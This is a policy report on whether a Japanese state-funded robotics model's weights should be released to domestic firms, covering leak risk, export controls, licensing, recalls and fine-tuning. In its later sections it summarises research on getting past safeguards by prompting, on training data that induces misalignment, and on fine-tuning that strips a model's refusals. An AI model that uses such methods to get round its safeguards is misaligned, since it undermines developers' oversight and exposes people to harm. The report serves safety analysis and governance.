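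Firms that want to run a model often struggle with deployment and upkeep. In a survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications, 79% used open models, but only 51% of those had one in production, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that complaints about the quality of open models were rare. Large companies did only slightly better with open models than small ones, which suggests that money and staff do not fully solve the problem. If NEDO wants firms to use the weights, it may also have to pay for tools and support.

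Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the wider economic value of releasing weights, and had to infer likely benefits from research on open science and open-source software. The usage figures come mostly from text and coding work, and it is not yet known whether robot makers will adopt a model like Noetra's.

### Free models and weaker conditions

The most serious problem for a release condition is that capable weights are already free. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese open models and 723 million of American ones by March 2026. Mozilla puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. Firms that want a Japanese model can use LLM-jp-4.1, a set of three language models with up to 33 billion weights, which the National Institute of Informatics published in September 2026 under a licence that permits commercial use (春夏冬, *国産LLM「LLM-jp-4.1」公開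 商用可のApache 2.0で8B・32B・33Bの3モデル ツール呼び出しに対応*, 2026).

A downloaded foreign model also solves much of the cut-off problem. Its developer can stop publishing new versions but cannot switch off a copy in a Nagoya factory. METI wants Noetra's first model only to match the open models that Japanese firms commonly use, so the first release may give recipients little they could not already get.

Supporters of required release can reply that Noetra's later models should be different. METI argues that physical AI needs data that is scarce on the web, such as measurements of wear and heat, and that Japanese manufacturers will provide theirs only for a model they trust. If Noetra obtains that data, its weights could be worth far more than those of a free language model. The case for requiring release therefore depends mostly on models due in 2029 and 2031, and it becomes much weaker if open models for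 robots catch up before then.

Firms might be able to use even a unique model without its weights being released. Fsas Technologies and NTT West offer the Japanese model tsuzumi 2 to government offices, banks and manufacturers that handle sensitive information, and it runs on the customers' own machines without a cloud connection, according to クラウド Watch's *エフサステクノロジーズとNTT西日本、純国産LLMによるオンプレミスAI基盤を提供* (2026). This provides confidentiality and offline use through an ordinary commercial contract. But the supplier chooses its customers and prices, so a funder that preferred this route would need to require fair access, especially from a developer with Noetra's owners. Requiring fair access instead of release could meet most of firms' needs, although it would give them less freedom to alter the model.

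### Letting outsiders inspect the model

Supporters also argue that release helps safety because outsiders can examine a model only if they have access to it. With the weights, researchers can calculate how likely the model is to give each answer, study its internal states and see how further training changes it. They can also keep testing the same version, whereas a host may update the model between tests. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that claims about how well a closed model performs need special evidence. It also acknowledges that work with open weights can take a lot of computing power and expertise.

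However, outsiders can find serious faults without the weights. Before Fable 5's launch, US and British government testers and private organisations helped to probe its safeguards for thousands of hours, and Amazon's researchers later got past them by prompting the model. Anthropic could fix the reported fault for every user at once because it hosted the model. With released weights, each recipient has to install the fix, and an attacker can keep using the faulty copy.

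A domestic release is also a poor way to get outside scrutiny. NEDO promises the weights to businesses that build or use models but does not mention safety researchers, and foreign experts would have no access. If inspection is the aim, giving qualified testers the weights before each yearly release would make more sense.

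## Keeping weights within domestic firms

A domestic release differs from an open one only while every recipient keeps its copy private. If one copy reaches a public website, anyone can download it, and neither the developer nor the government can take it back. Whether Noetra's weights stay in Japan will depend partly on the rules for recipients and on how well the least careful recipient secures its servers.

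### Who counts as a domestic firm

The simplest definition of a domestic firm is a company that is registered in the funding country and does research or production there. NEDO uses much the same test for applicants but has set none for recipients. The licence tests in its special terms do not include nationality, and a firm that Noetra nominates for an exclusive right does not have to be Japanese.

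Registration is easy to check, but foreign-owned subsidiaries would also qualify. The German robot maker Kuka, for example, belongs to the Chinese group Midea and sells in Japan through a local company. If that company did some research in Japan, it could receive the weights, and colleagues in Germany and China would probably want to use them too. Ownership also matters little under Japan's export-control law. METI's *Request for Your Cooperation for Compliance* (2021), a handout for university staff, explains that a foreign-affiliated company in Japan does not count as a foreign corporation.

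US chip rules depend on who owns a company. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), the US Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that its licence requirement for advanced chips covers subsidiaries of companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, wherever the subsidiary operates. A November 2026 rule on data centres extends this ownership test to the "ultimate parent", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Under that rule's test, Kuka's Japanese company would count as Chinese.

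A recipient could also pass both tests when it gets the weights and be bought by a foreign fund a year later. In April 2026, according to METI, Japanese ministers recommended that an Asian private equity fund halt its purchase of a machine-tool maker.

A domestic firm is therefore better defined as a company that is registered in the funding country, does research or production there, and has no ultimate parent in a country the funder excludes. This definition would admit the Japanese subsidiary of an American firm, which may employ hundreds of Japanese engineers, and could exclude Kuka's Japanese subsidiary. The licence would also have to require recipients to report a change of owner and delete the weights if they no longer qualify, although NEDO would find deletion hard to verify.

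### Domestic firms with business abroad

Even a good definition only settles who may receive the weights. Yaskawa, one of the robot makers in Noetra, is clearly Japanese but has factories in China. If it installed the model in one of them, the copy would be subject to Chinese law and local staff would have physical access to it. NEDO could require every copy to stay in Japan and let overseas plants use the model remotely, but those plants could not then run it offline, which is one of the main reasons for having the weights.

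A copy in Japan can also be partly under foreign control. Many firms don't own suitable chips and would rent them, often from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Even if the weights were in a Tokyo data centre, an American company would run the machines. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order such a company to hand over data it controls in any country. Banning foreign clouds would remove this risk, but would hurt smaller firms most. A compromise would be to allow foreign clouds only if the recipient holds the encryption keys and the chips keep the weights encrypted in memory during use (confidential computing).

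The hardest case is a robot that a Japanese company sells abroad with the model inside. The programme can't meet METI's target for the world robot market without exports, and robots that have to work offline must store the weights on board. The maker can encrypt the stored weights, but the robot has to decrypt them to use them, and an owner with enough time and equipment may be able to extract them.

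The maker could limit the loss by putting a small, specialised derivative in the robot and keeping the full model on servers in Japan. Someone who extracted the derivative would get a model that controls only one type of machine, which is worth less than the full model. A licence that kept every derivative in Japan would defeat the purpose of the programme, so NEDO will probably have to decide which ones recipients may export.

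### Contracts and secrecy

The licence is the most direct way to impose such rules. It can forbid onward transfer, limit where copies are stored and who can access them, and let NEDO inspect. NEDO already does some of this with its contractor, Noetra. If a bidder's measures against technology leaks look inadequate, NEDO can attach conditions to the award, and it can check the measures again later. Noetra must also pass the necessary terms on to its subcontractors, and these duties outlast the contract. NEDO could impose similar requirements on recipients.

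However, a contract binds only the parties to it. Under the contract, NEDO could sue a recipient that leaked the weights, but not a stranger who downloaded them from a file-sharing site. The recipient might also be too small to pay for the damage.

Japan's Unfair Competition Prevention Act lets the owner of a trade secret take legal action against outsiders who obtain it knowing that someone else stole it. The owner must have kept the information secret, which gets harder to show as the number of recipients grows. Since 2019 the act has separately protected data that a business shares with selected customers under access controls. A domestic release fits that description fairly well, but a court would have to decide whether weights qualify, and the remedies are only civil. Neither kind of protection helps much once anonymous users in many countries are sharing the file.

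Trade law probably does not forbid Japan from limiting the weights to Japanese firms. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules prohibit subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods instead of imported ones, and this limit does neither. Another government could still complain if a cheap Japanese model seriously harmed its own industry. The WTO's services agreement is a further risk because it requires a country to treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own in the sectors it has opened. A foreign-owned software company in Japan might challenge the limit on that basis, unless Japan has reserved the right to favour domestic firms in its subsidies. The agreement also has an exception for essential security interests.

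### Export control in Japan

Japan controls exports of sensitive technology under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. A firm needs a licence from METI to export goods or technology on a control list, or unlisted items if there is a risk of military use, which officials call catch-all control. The law covers carrying listed technology abroad on a USB drive as well as sending it electronically, according to the University of Tsukuba's *Definition of "resident" or "non-resident"*.

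Some transfers inside Japan count too. If a resident gives listed technology to a non-resident, the law treats this as an export even if both are in the same room. Residence does not depend on nationality: according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, foreigners can qualify if they work at an office in Japan or stay for six months. Transfers between residents used to be free of control. Since May 2022 a licence has also been necessary when the person receiving the technology is a resident under strong foreign influence. METI describes three such categories:

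- people under the control of a foreign government, company or university by contract, such as a professor at a Japanese university who also has a post at a foreign one;
- people who depend financially on a foreign government, such as a student on its scholarship;
- people who act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions.

METI adds that these people are not necessarily a security concern. The institution only has to check whether the rule applies and, if it does, get a licence first.

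These rules would give a domestic release some legal backing if Japan's list covered weights, but it does not appear to. The most recent additions, which took effect in February 2026, were peptide-making machines, certain metal powders and a class of programmable modules, according to METI's *外為法関連の制度改正について* (2025). A recipient of Noetra's weights would therefore not normally have to ask about an employee's foreign ties before giving them access.

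However, METI might treat the weights as listed technology if a model trained on manufacturers' data could reproduce listed technical knowledge, such as how to make a controlled machine tool. Under catch-all control, METI can also notify a firm that a particular transfer needs a licence, but only if METI knows about the transfer beforehand.

Japan recently began requiring firms to report to METI before they sign certain deals that would take selected technologies abroad, for instance by investing in a foreign company or hiring one to manufacture for them. In 2024 an advisory council to METI observed that the government can tighten controls on goods when a military use comes to light, but that technology is hard to control after a transfer, according to *日本の安全保障貿易管理・経済安全保障政策の動向* (2026) by CISTEC, a Japanese centre for export-control information. CISTEC (2025) reports that the first fifteen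 technologies included those for making ceramic capacitors and materials for carbon fibre, and that METI later added others, such as battery production. None of the technologies that CISTEC names is an AI model. If METI added Noetra's weights to the list, it would learn of a planned transfer to an overseas plant while it could still object.

### Model weights in US export rules

The United States listed model weights as a controlled export for a time. In January 2025 the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, created a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the control required a licence to export weights to any country if the model had taken more than 10^26 computing operations to train, but it did not cover models with public weights. A domestic-only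 model of that size would have been subject to the control, but its developer could have escaped it by publishing the weights.

The framework also set conditions on storage. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that only companies headquartered in the most trusted countries could hold the weights outside those countries. Their data centres had to meet strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff and supply chains. This is a useful model for a release condition because it regulates both who holds the weights and where they are stored.

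The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, but the text remained in the regulations. In May 2026 the law firm Pillsbury was still advising exporters to check their transactions against it. Morrison Foerster reports that the bureau removed most of the framework on 19 November 2026, including the entry for weights, so US rules no longer list weights.

A government can still restrict a model without listing it, as the US did with Anthropic's models in June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The order was the first on those grounds to cover every foreign person worldwide, and a customer with employees in Canada has challenged it in court.

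The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the bureau had previously held that foreigners' use of software on an American server was not an export, provided they could not download it. Making software available for download abroad did count as an export. Handing over weights is therefore much closer than hosted access to what export law has traditionally covered.

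A strict nationality rule can also restrict a developer's own staff. The June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States until a second letter exempted them for Mythos 5 two weeks later. Japan would have a similar problem if it barred foreign engineers from handling the weights, especially since NEDO's selection criteria favoured bidders who could attract varied talent and work with international partners.

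### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. It reviewed each researcher's application individually before sharing the weights. Despite this vetting, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan about a week later. Meta had copies taken down from some websites but could not stop the weights from spreading.

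The Mistral leak is a closer parallel to Japan's plan because the weights leaked from a business that had permission to hold them, as Noetra's recipients would. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access. The copy carried a watermark, but this did not stop the leak.

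Two leaks are too few to estimate how often recipients lose weights, and both models were much weaker than current ones. Public cases also undercount losses. A leak is visible when someone posts the model online, but a competitor or an intelligence agency that steals one has strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

### How well recipients would have to guard their copies

The standard work on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. It identifies 38 ways of attacking weights and defines five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop. The right-hand column below applies the levels to a firm with a copy of Noetra's model.

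| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What a recipient would need, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs with about $1,000 and a few days | Up-to-date software, strong passwords and two-step login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers with about $10,000, looking for easy targets | Weights only on managed servers, never on laptops; access limited to staff who need it |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders, with up to about $1 million | Very few copies, with every access logged; checks on staff; outside experts who try to break in |
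| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies, at about $10 million | Confidential computing, guarded premises and tight limits on how much data can leave the system |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, at up to about $1 billion | Isolated networks, special hardware and help from national security agencies |

A well-run manufacturer might reach SL2 easily. But an insider leaked Mistral's model, and a firm needs SL3 to have a good chance of stopping insiders. Japan's concern about foreign competitors also suggests a need for SL3 or higher, since industrial spies have more money and patience than ordinary hackers. Few small manufacturers could meet that standard, and in 2024 Nevo and colleagues thought that even leading AI companies would need years to reach the highest level.

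One of RAND's main recommendations is to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, whereas a domestic release spreads them across many firms. NEDO could reduce the risk by matching the required security level to the model's value, for example SL2 for an ordinary first release and SL3 for the more valuable models due later. A firm that couldn't meet the standard could use the model on the servers of a recipient that did, which would also reduce the number of copies.

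### How the number of recipients changes the risk

The chance of a leak rises with the number of recipients. Suppose that each one has a probability *p* of leaking the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* recipients leaks them that year is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over five years the exponent becomes 5*n*.

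The figures below are illustrative, because nobody has measured *p*. Forty-four is the number of Noetra's investors, but there could be many more recipients.

| Recipients | Yearly leak probability for each | At least one leak in a year | At least one leak in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 44 | 1% | 36% | 89% |
| 44 | 0.1% | 4% | 20% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 39% | 92% |

If each of 44 firms has a 1% yearly risk of a leak, a leak within five years is very likely, even though any one firm might consider its own risk acceptable. Keeping the five-year risk below 5% would require a yearly probability of no more than about 1 in 4,300 at each firm. Wider release can also undo the benefit of better security. A leak is slightly more likely with 500 recipients at 0.1% each than with 44 at 1%.

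Leaks would not be independent, because many recipients would use the same software, cloud provider or security contractor. If each firm's own probability of a leak stays the same, this correlation lowers the chance of at least one leak, since leaks tend to happen together. In the extreme case, where either all 44 firms leak or none does, that chance is 1% a year. This is an improvement for weights, because the first leak causes most of the harm. But shared systems can also raise every firm's probability at once. For instance, a flaw in the website from which recipients download the weights would expose all of them, however careful they were.

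Security would also vary between firms. If 43 recipients each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a year and one had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 14%, compared with 4% if all 44 were at 0.1%. NEDO would therefore reduce the risk more by finding and excluding the least secure recipient than by cutting recipients at random.

The harm from a leak would depend partly on whether similar models were already public. It would also depend on which models the firm held. A firm that leaked the 2026 model would not yet have the more capable one due in 2029. NEDO could refuse to give that firm later models if it could identify the firm as the source, for example by marking each copy.

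## Control over fine-tuning after weights are handed over

A recipient that never leaks its copy can still train it to do things the developer would not have allowed. Whether anyone can prevent or undo that depends on four powers:

- to see what a user trains the model on;
- to refuse the training, or to refuse to run the result;
- to correct the model when someone later finds a fault;
- to withdraw it.

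A host has all four because the weights stay on its computers. After a handover, the recipient has all four, and the developer and the state can act only through the recipient.

| Power | Hosted fine-tuning | Domestic release | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | The host, from the uploaded data | The recipient; others only if the licence requires reports | The user alone |
| Refuse | The host, before or after training | The owner of the rights, by contract, with no technical block | Nobody in practice |
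| Correct | The host, for all customers | The developer offers a fix and the recipient installs it | The developer publishes a fix and hopes that users notice |
| Withdraw | The host, within hours | The owner ends the licence and the recipient deletes its copy | Nobody in practice |

### Fine-tuning on the host's computers

In hosted fine-tuning, the host trains a copy of the model on examples that the customer uploads, and can screen them first.

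Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in harmful ways its developer did not intend. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) argues that even examples of good behaviour can have this effect. If so, a host cannot rely on screening for bad examples.

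Better tools for screening training data may help. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), an AI model reads sample rows from a dataset and an auditor's report on it, then scores the data on four features that earlier research has linked to broad misalignment. A classifier then flags individual rows that would contribute to misalignment if a model trained on many like them, so the host can remove the flagged rows. Checking rows individually will probably still miss some harm that comes from combinations of harmless-looking rows.

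A host that misses a bad dataset can still catch the problem by testing the tuned model or watching what customers do with it, and can then shut the model down. Compared with handing over the weights, these later controls are a bigger advantage than the screening itself.

Hosted fine-tuning does not suit manufacturers whose data is too confidential to upload. The host's control is also incomplete, because a customer can use the model's answers to train a different model, which the host cannot control. This is called distillation.

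### What a recipient can do unseen

Once a firm has the weights, it can fine-tune them or remove their safeguards on its own machines without telling anyone. Most manufacturers have good reasons to be careful, since they would be held responsible for a dangerous robot. But the developer no longer sees the fine-tuning data, and neither does the government.

A funder could regain some of that visibility by requiring the proposed safety card for every derivative and having it also state the general type of data and the training method. The firm would not have to disclose the data itself. The cards would help much more with honest mistakes than with deliberate misuse, because the firm fills them in.

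The licence could also require approval before some kinds of fine-tuning, for example on data about dangerous pathogens. A firm would still have the technical ability to go ahead without approval, and NEDO might find out only after an accident.

### What a licence can do

A licence can forbid certain uses of the model or changes to it, and can require recipients to bind their own customers to the same terms. It can also let the owner terminate the agreement if a recipient breaks it, ending the recipient's right to use the model.

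Ordinary termination clauses, however, apply only after a breach, and a firm that used a faulty model exactly as agreed has not breached its licence. A licence meant to protect safety therefore also needs a clause that lets the owner suspend use because of a fault in the model.

When someone breaks a model's licence, a party to the contract can sue for breach, and a copyright owner can sue people who copy or adapt the work without permission. Someone injured by a derivative model usually can't do either, and has to rely on the general law of negligence or defective products. If copyright turns out not to cover weights, the owner mostly has to rely on the contract. The duty to pass on the licence terms then binds later firms only if each firm in the chain gets the next one to agree.

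### How well restrictions survive in practice

Many open models already have licences that restrict use. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found that 12.1% of the models it examined on Hugging Face had a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which lists forbidden uses, while 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence.

These restrictions tend to disappear as others build on the models. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains from a training dataset, through a model on Hugging Face, to an application on the code-sharing site GitHub. When a model had a licence written specifically for AI, only 4.2% of the steps from model to application kept that type of licence. In 77.9% of those steps, the application instead had a permissive licence, which lets people do almost anything. StarCoder, a code-writing model, had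 321 applications with a known licence, and 314 of them had dropped its terms.

An earlier audit by the same group, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), found that 35.5% of the steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. The two figures are not directly comparable because the samples differ, but both studies found large losses.

Those studies cover applications, but a funder also needs to know about altered models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licences of models on Hugging Face with those of their derivatives. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Gemma derivatives that had a different licence most often used Apache-2.0 or MIT, which are permissive and lack Gemma's restrictions.

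Much non-compliance with licences is probably careless. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 permissively labelled models and datasets from leading organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Only seven included both the licence text and a copyright notice, which are among the easiest requirements to meet.

A missing label does not prove that anyone used a model in a forbidden way, and the original terms may still apply in law. Compliance should also be better in a domestic release, because NEDO would know who the recipients are and could make each one sign. The greater risk arises when a recipient sells a derivative to customers who have never dealt with NEDO.

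### When the state owns the model

State ownership changes who can enforce the licence. Under the special terms, the copyright transferred to NEDO includes the right to adapt a work and the original author's rights over works derived from it. So if copyright covers the weights, NEDO rather than Noetra decides who may make derivatives. Noetra also agrees not to exercise its moral rights in the transferred works. In Japan, these rights normally let an author object to changes even after selling the copyright.

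If NEDO grants a firm an exclusive "priority" right, that firm must deal with any infringement at its own expense, with NEDO's cooperation. If nobody has such a right, the special terms do not make anyone responsible for this, and NEDO would have to do it as owner.

In this role, NEDO has no sales to lose by acting against a large company, and it can withhold next year's model from a firm that breaks the terms. But it may hesitate to sue the companies it is trying to help, and it doesn't have Noetra's engineers, who are more likely to recognise a harmful derivative. The recipients' licence could solve the second problem by letting Noetra inspect derivatives and issue corrections on NEDO's behalf.

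### When a modifier takes on legal duties in the EU

The law can also place duties on a firm that modifies a model, whatever the model's licence says. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risks of the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

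Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10^24. If a manufacturer fine-tunes all the weights on 100 million tokens, about a thousand long manuals, it uses 6 × 10^19 operations, around 1/33,000 of the threshold. It would need to train on 3.3 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

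Almost no recipient would do that. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning will not make a firm a provider. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide who should write new documentation, but it is a poor measure of danger because removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a computing threshold with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases risks, which would catch more of the dangerous changes.

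The threshold can be much lower if the firm doesn't know how much computing the original model took and cannot estimate it. In that case, the European Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. The model in the example would normally count as one without systemic risk, so its threshold would drop to 3.3 × 10^22, a sixtieth of the earlier figure. A release condition should therefore require the developer to tell recipients how much computing it used.

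When a modifier becomes a provider, its obligations normally cover only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, however, the Commission relies mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail.

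Another rule applies regardless of how much computing the modification uses. A firm that modifies an AI system so that it becomes high-risk, for instance by adapting a general chatbot for a sensitive purpose, becomes the provider of that system, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the EU has also moved the AI requirements for machinery into its separate machinery rules, which will matter more to robot makers.

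Japanese firms come under these rules if they sell in Europe. If a Japanese robot maker exports a robot containing Noetra's model there, the Commission would normally treat Noetra as the model's provider. But if Noetra has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use, the robot maker becomes the provider instead, however little it changed the model. A domestic-only licence could therefore shift the legal duties to the exporter, who would need Noetra's documentation to meet them. NEDO could become the provider if it supplied the model in Europe under its own name, since the act's definition includes public agencies that have a model developed for them.

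Hacker and Holweg argue that a firm that substantially modifies a model becomes a "manufacturer" under the EU's revised product liability rules and may have to pay for harm from defects. They want those rules and the AI Act to use the same test for a substantial change, so that a firm would not be a manufacturer under one and a mere user under the other.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It distinguishes between developers and businesses that use AI to provide products or services. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, explains that a business becomes a developer if it changes a model significantly. For advanced models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the ministry's guidelines give examples of changes that could make a modifier responsible for safety:

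- retraining at least a third of the weights;
- fine-tuning that changes what the system is for or how risky it is;
- changing its architecture;
- building it into a "high-impact" system, such as one used in healthcare or energy supply;
- deploying it in a new setting that widens its use.

South Korea's one-third threshold applies to weights, while the EU's applies to computing, so the two can give opposite results. Full fine-tuning on a small dataset changes every weight, so it could meet the Korean threshold while falling far below the EU's. An adapter doesn't change the original weights, so it would have to count for another reason, such as a change in risk. The Korean examples come closer to measuring danger, but they apply only to very large models, and the guidelines are not legally binding.

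Enforcement is light so far. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, reports that the ministry is generally holding off on investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. The rules are also still changing. Amendments took effect in July 2026, but those the law firm Shin & Kim describes mostly concern promoting AI and access to it. In August the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, asked the ministry to delay a draft notice on safety duties until it had finished revising the act.

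Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no threshold for modifiers. It requires businesses to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harmful cases and give guidance, but it has no fines. MIC and METI's voluntary guidelines, *AI事業者ガイドライン* (2026), set out common principles for all businesses and further ones for those involved with advanced AI systems. Japan's Product Liability Act covers defective robots, even when the fault is in their software, but not software supplied on its own. A recipient that fine-tunes Noetra's model and uses it only in Japan therefore has few AI-specific legal duties, and most of NEDO's control would have to come from the licence.

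### A flaw found after 200 firms have built on the model

Suppose Noetra discovers, a year after releasing a model, that a certain pattern of reflected light makes the model overlook a person standing in a robot's path. By then, 200 recipients have made derivatives, and some have sold robots that contain them.

If the 200 firms were customers of a hosted service, Noetra could add a filter or switch the model off the same day. A permanent repair would take longer because each customer's version comes from the faulty model. Noetra would have to correct the original and then repeat each customer's fine-tuning, using that customer's data if it had kept it.

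After a domestic release, Noetra has to start by warning people about a flaw. NEDO should have a list of the 200 recipients, but the recipients also have to warn their own customers. If 95% of recipients act on the warning and each reaches 80% of its customers, only 76% of all customers hear about it, assuming each recipient has the same number. Hacker and Holweg propose a database of models and their modifications for the EU. A similar register in Japan would show Noetra which products might have the flaw. The warning could also help someone who wanted to cause an accident, so Noetra might tell recipients before the public, though 200 firms are unlikely to keep it secret for long.

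Each recipient then has to find out whether its derivative still has the flaw, since fine-tuning may have weakened it or made it worse. Noetra can supply test images. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping a copy of the base model, because running the same test on both versions helps show where a fault came from. If the derivative fails, the firm can try several ways to repair it.

The quickest fix is a separate filter that detects the pattern and stops the robot. It works however the firm has altered the weights, as long as it receives the same camera images as the model. For robots without an internet connection, a technician may have to install it on site.

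A more thorough repair is for each firm to repeat its fine-tuning on a corrected model from Noetra. A firm can do this only if it has kept its data and training settings, and it has to test the result again. If the work takes one engineer two weeks at each of the 200 firms, the total is 400 weeks, or about eight years of work for one person.

Noetra could also publish the difference between the faulty and corrected weights for firms to add to their own:

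new weights = derivative's weights + (corrected weights − faulty weights)

This takes almost no computing, but it works directly only if the derivative has the same structure as the original. It may also fail to remove the flaw, or make the model worse at what the firm trained it to do, because the correction was worked out for different weights. A firm with a compressed or merged model might have to rebuild it from the corrected original.

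If no repair works, NEDO can order recipients to stop using the model, provided the licence allows this even when they have not breached it. It can demand written confirmation that they have deleted their copies, but it cannot easily check for backups. A firm whose production line depends on the model also has a strong incentive to delay, which NEDO could reduce by offering an older model or temporary hosted access.

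Noetra could try to keep a remote off switch by supplying software that runs the model only after a regular online check. That would not suit offline robots, and a recipient could run the weights with other software. It would be more practical to require every recipient to be able to stop its own systems. South Korea already requires businesses that use high-impact AI to be able to pause or disable it. These businesses must also send feedback to the developer, who must take it into account in updates.

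If 95% of the recipients complied with the recall within a month, ten firms would still be using the faulty model, possibly in thousands of robots. NEDO could contact those ten and refuse them later models. After an open release, neither NEDO nor Noetra would know how many users still had the faulty model or who they were.

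## How safeguards are lost

A model can lose its developer's safeguards in three ways once its weights are released. Safeguards that run on the host's computers are not included with the weights. A firm can accidentally weaken the safeguards in the weights while fine-tuning the model for its own work. And someone who wants an unrestricted model can deliberately remove them.

Under a programme like Japan's, accidental erosion will probably be the most common way safeguards are lost. NEDO wants manufacturers to fine-tune the model, and few of them have any reason to attack its safeguards. Deliberate removal is likely to be rarer but can do much more harm.

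### Safeguards that stay with the host

Test results for a hosted service do not apply to a recipient's copy of the model, which can run without the service's filters. Suppose Noetra tests its model behind filters and finds that 2% of harmful requests succeed. Without the filters, the figure might be 30%, and that would be the starting rate for a recipient's copy. A funder therefore needs test results for the weights alone.

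*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that an ability can be acceptable in a hosted model but too dangerous to release. A host's controls reduce the risk, whereas people who download a model can alter it and use it in settings the developer never considered. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Z.AI publishes weights itself, so it has no obvious interest in exaggerating the danger.

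### Erosion by ordinary fine-tuning

Researchers have known since 2023 that training a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on two general collections of questions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average than the originals. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a hosted model, so hosting a model does not prevent further training from weakening its safeguards.

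*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment at Canada's National Research Council on two newer models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The researchers gave each fine-tuned version 440 harmful requests, ranging from hate speech to unqualified medical advice, and used a separate program to judge how many it fulfilled. The share rose substantially in every case where the training data was written by humans. This happened even though the researchers froze the original weights and trained only adapters.

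To find the cause, the researchers kept the questions in the training data but replaced the human answers with ones the smaller model had written itself. Harmfulness then rose much less. Most of the damage therefore came from material that was new to the model, in content or format, and little came from further training itself.

That is awkward for manufacturers, because they fine-tune a model to teach it something new. Fault logs and equipment manuals look very different from the text a general model was trained on. But Fraser and colleagues used general questions and answers, so factory data could erode safeguards more or less than they found.

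*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with up to 8 billion weights and found that harmless fine-tuning again made them more harmful, with little loss of ability. Its harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a model complies with harmful requests in a specific and convincing way. The 8-billion-weight chat version of Llama 3 averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. For each figure, the researchers tried 40 training configurations and kept the most harmful one that left general ability largely intact, so a typical firm's fine-tuning would probably weaken safeguards less.

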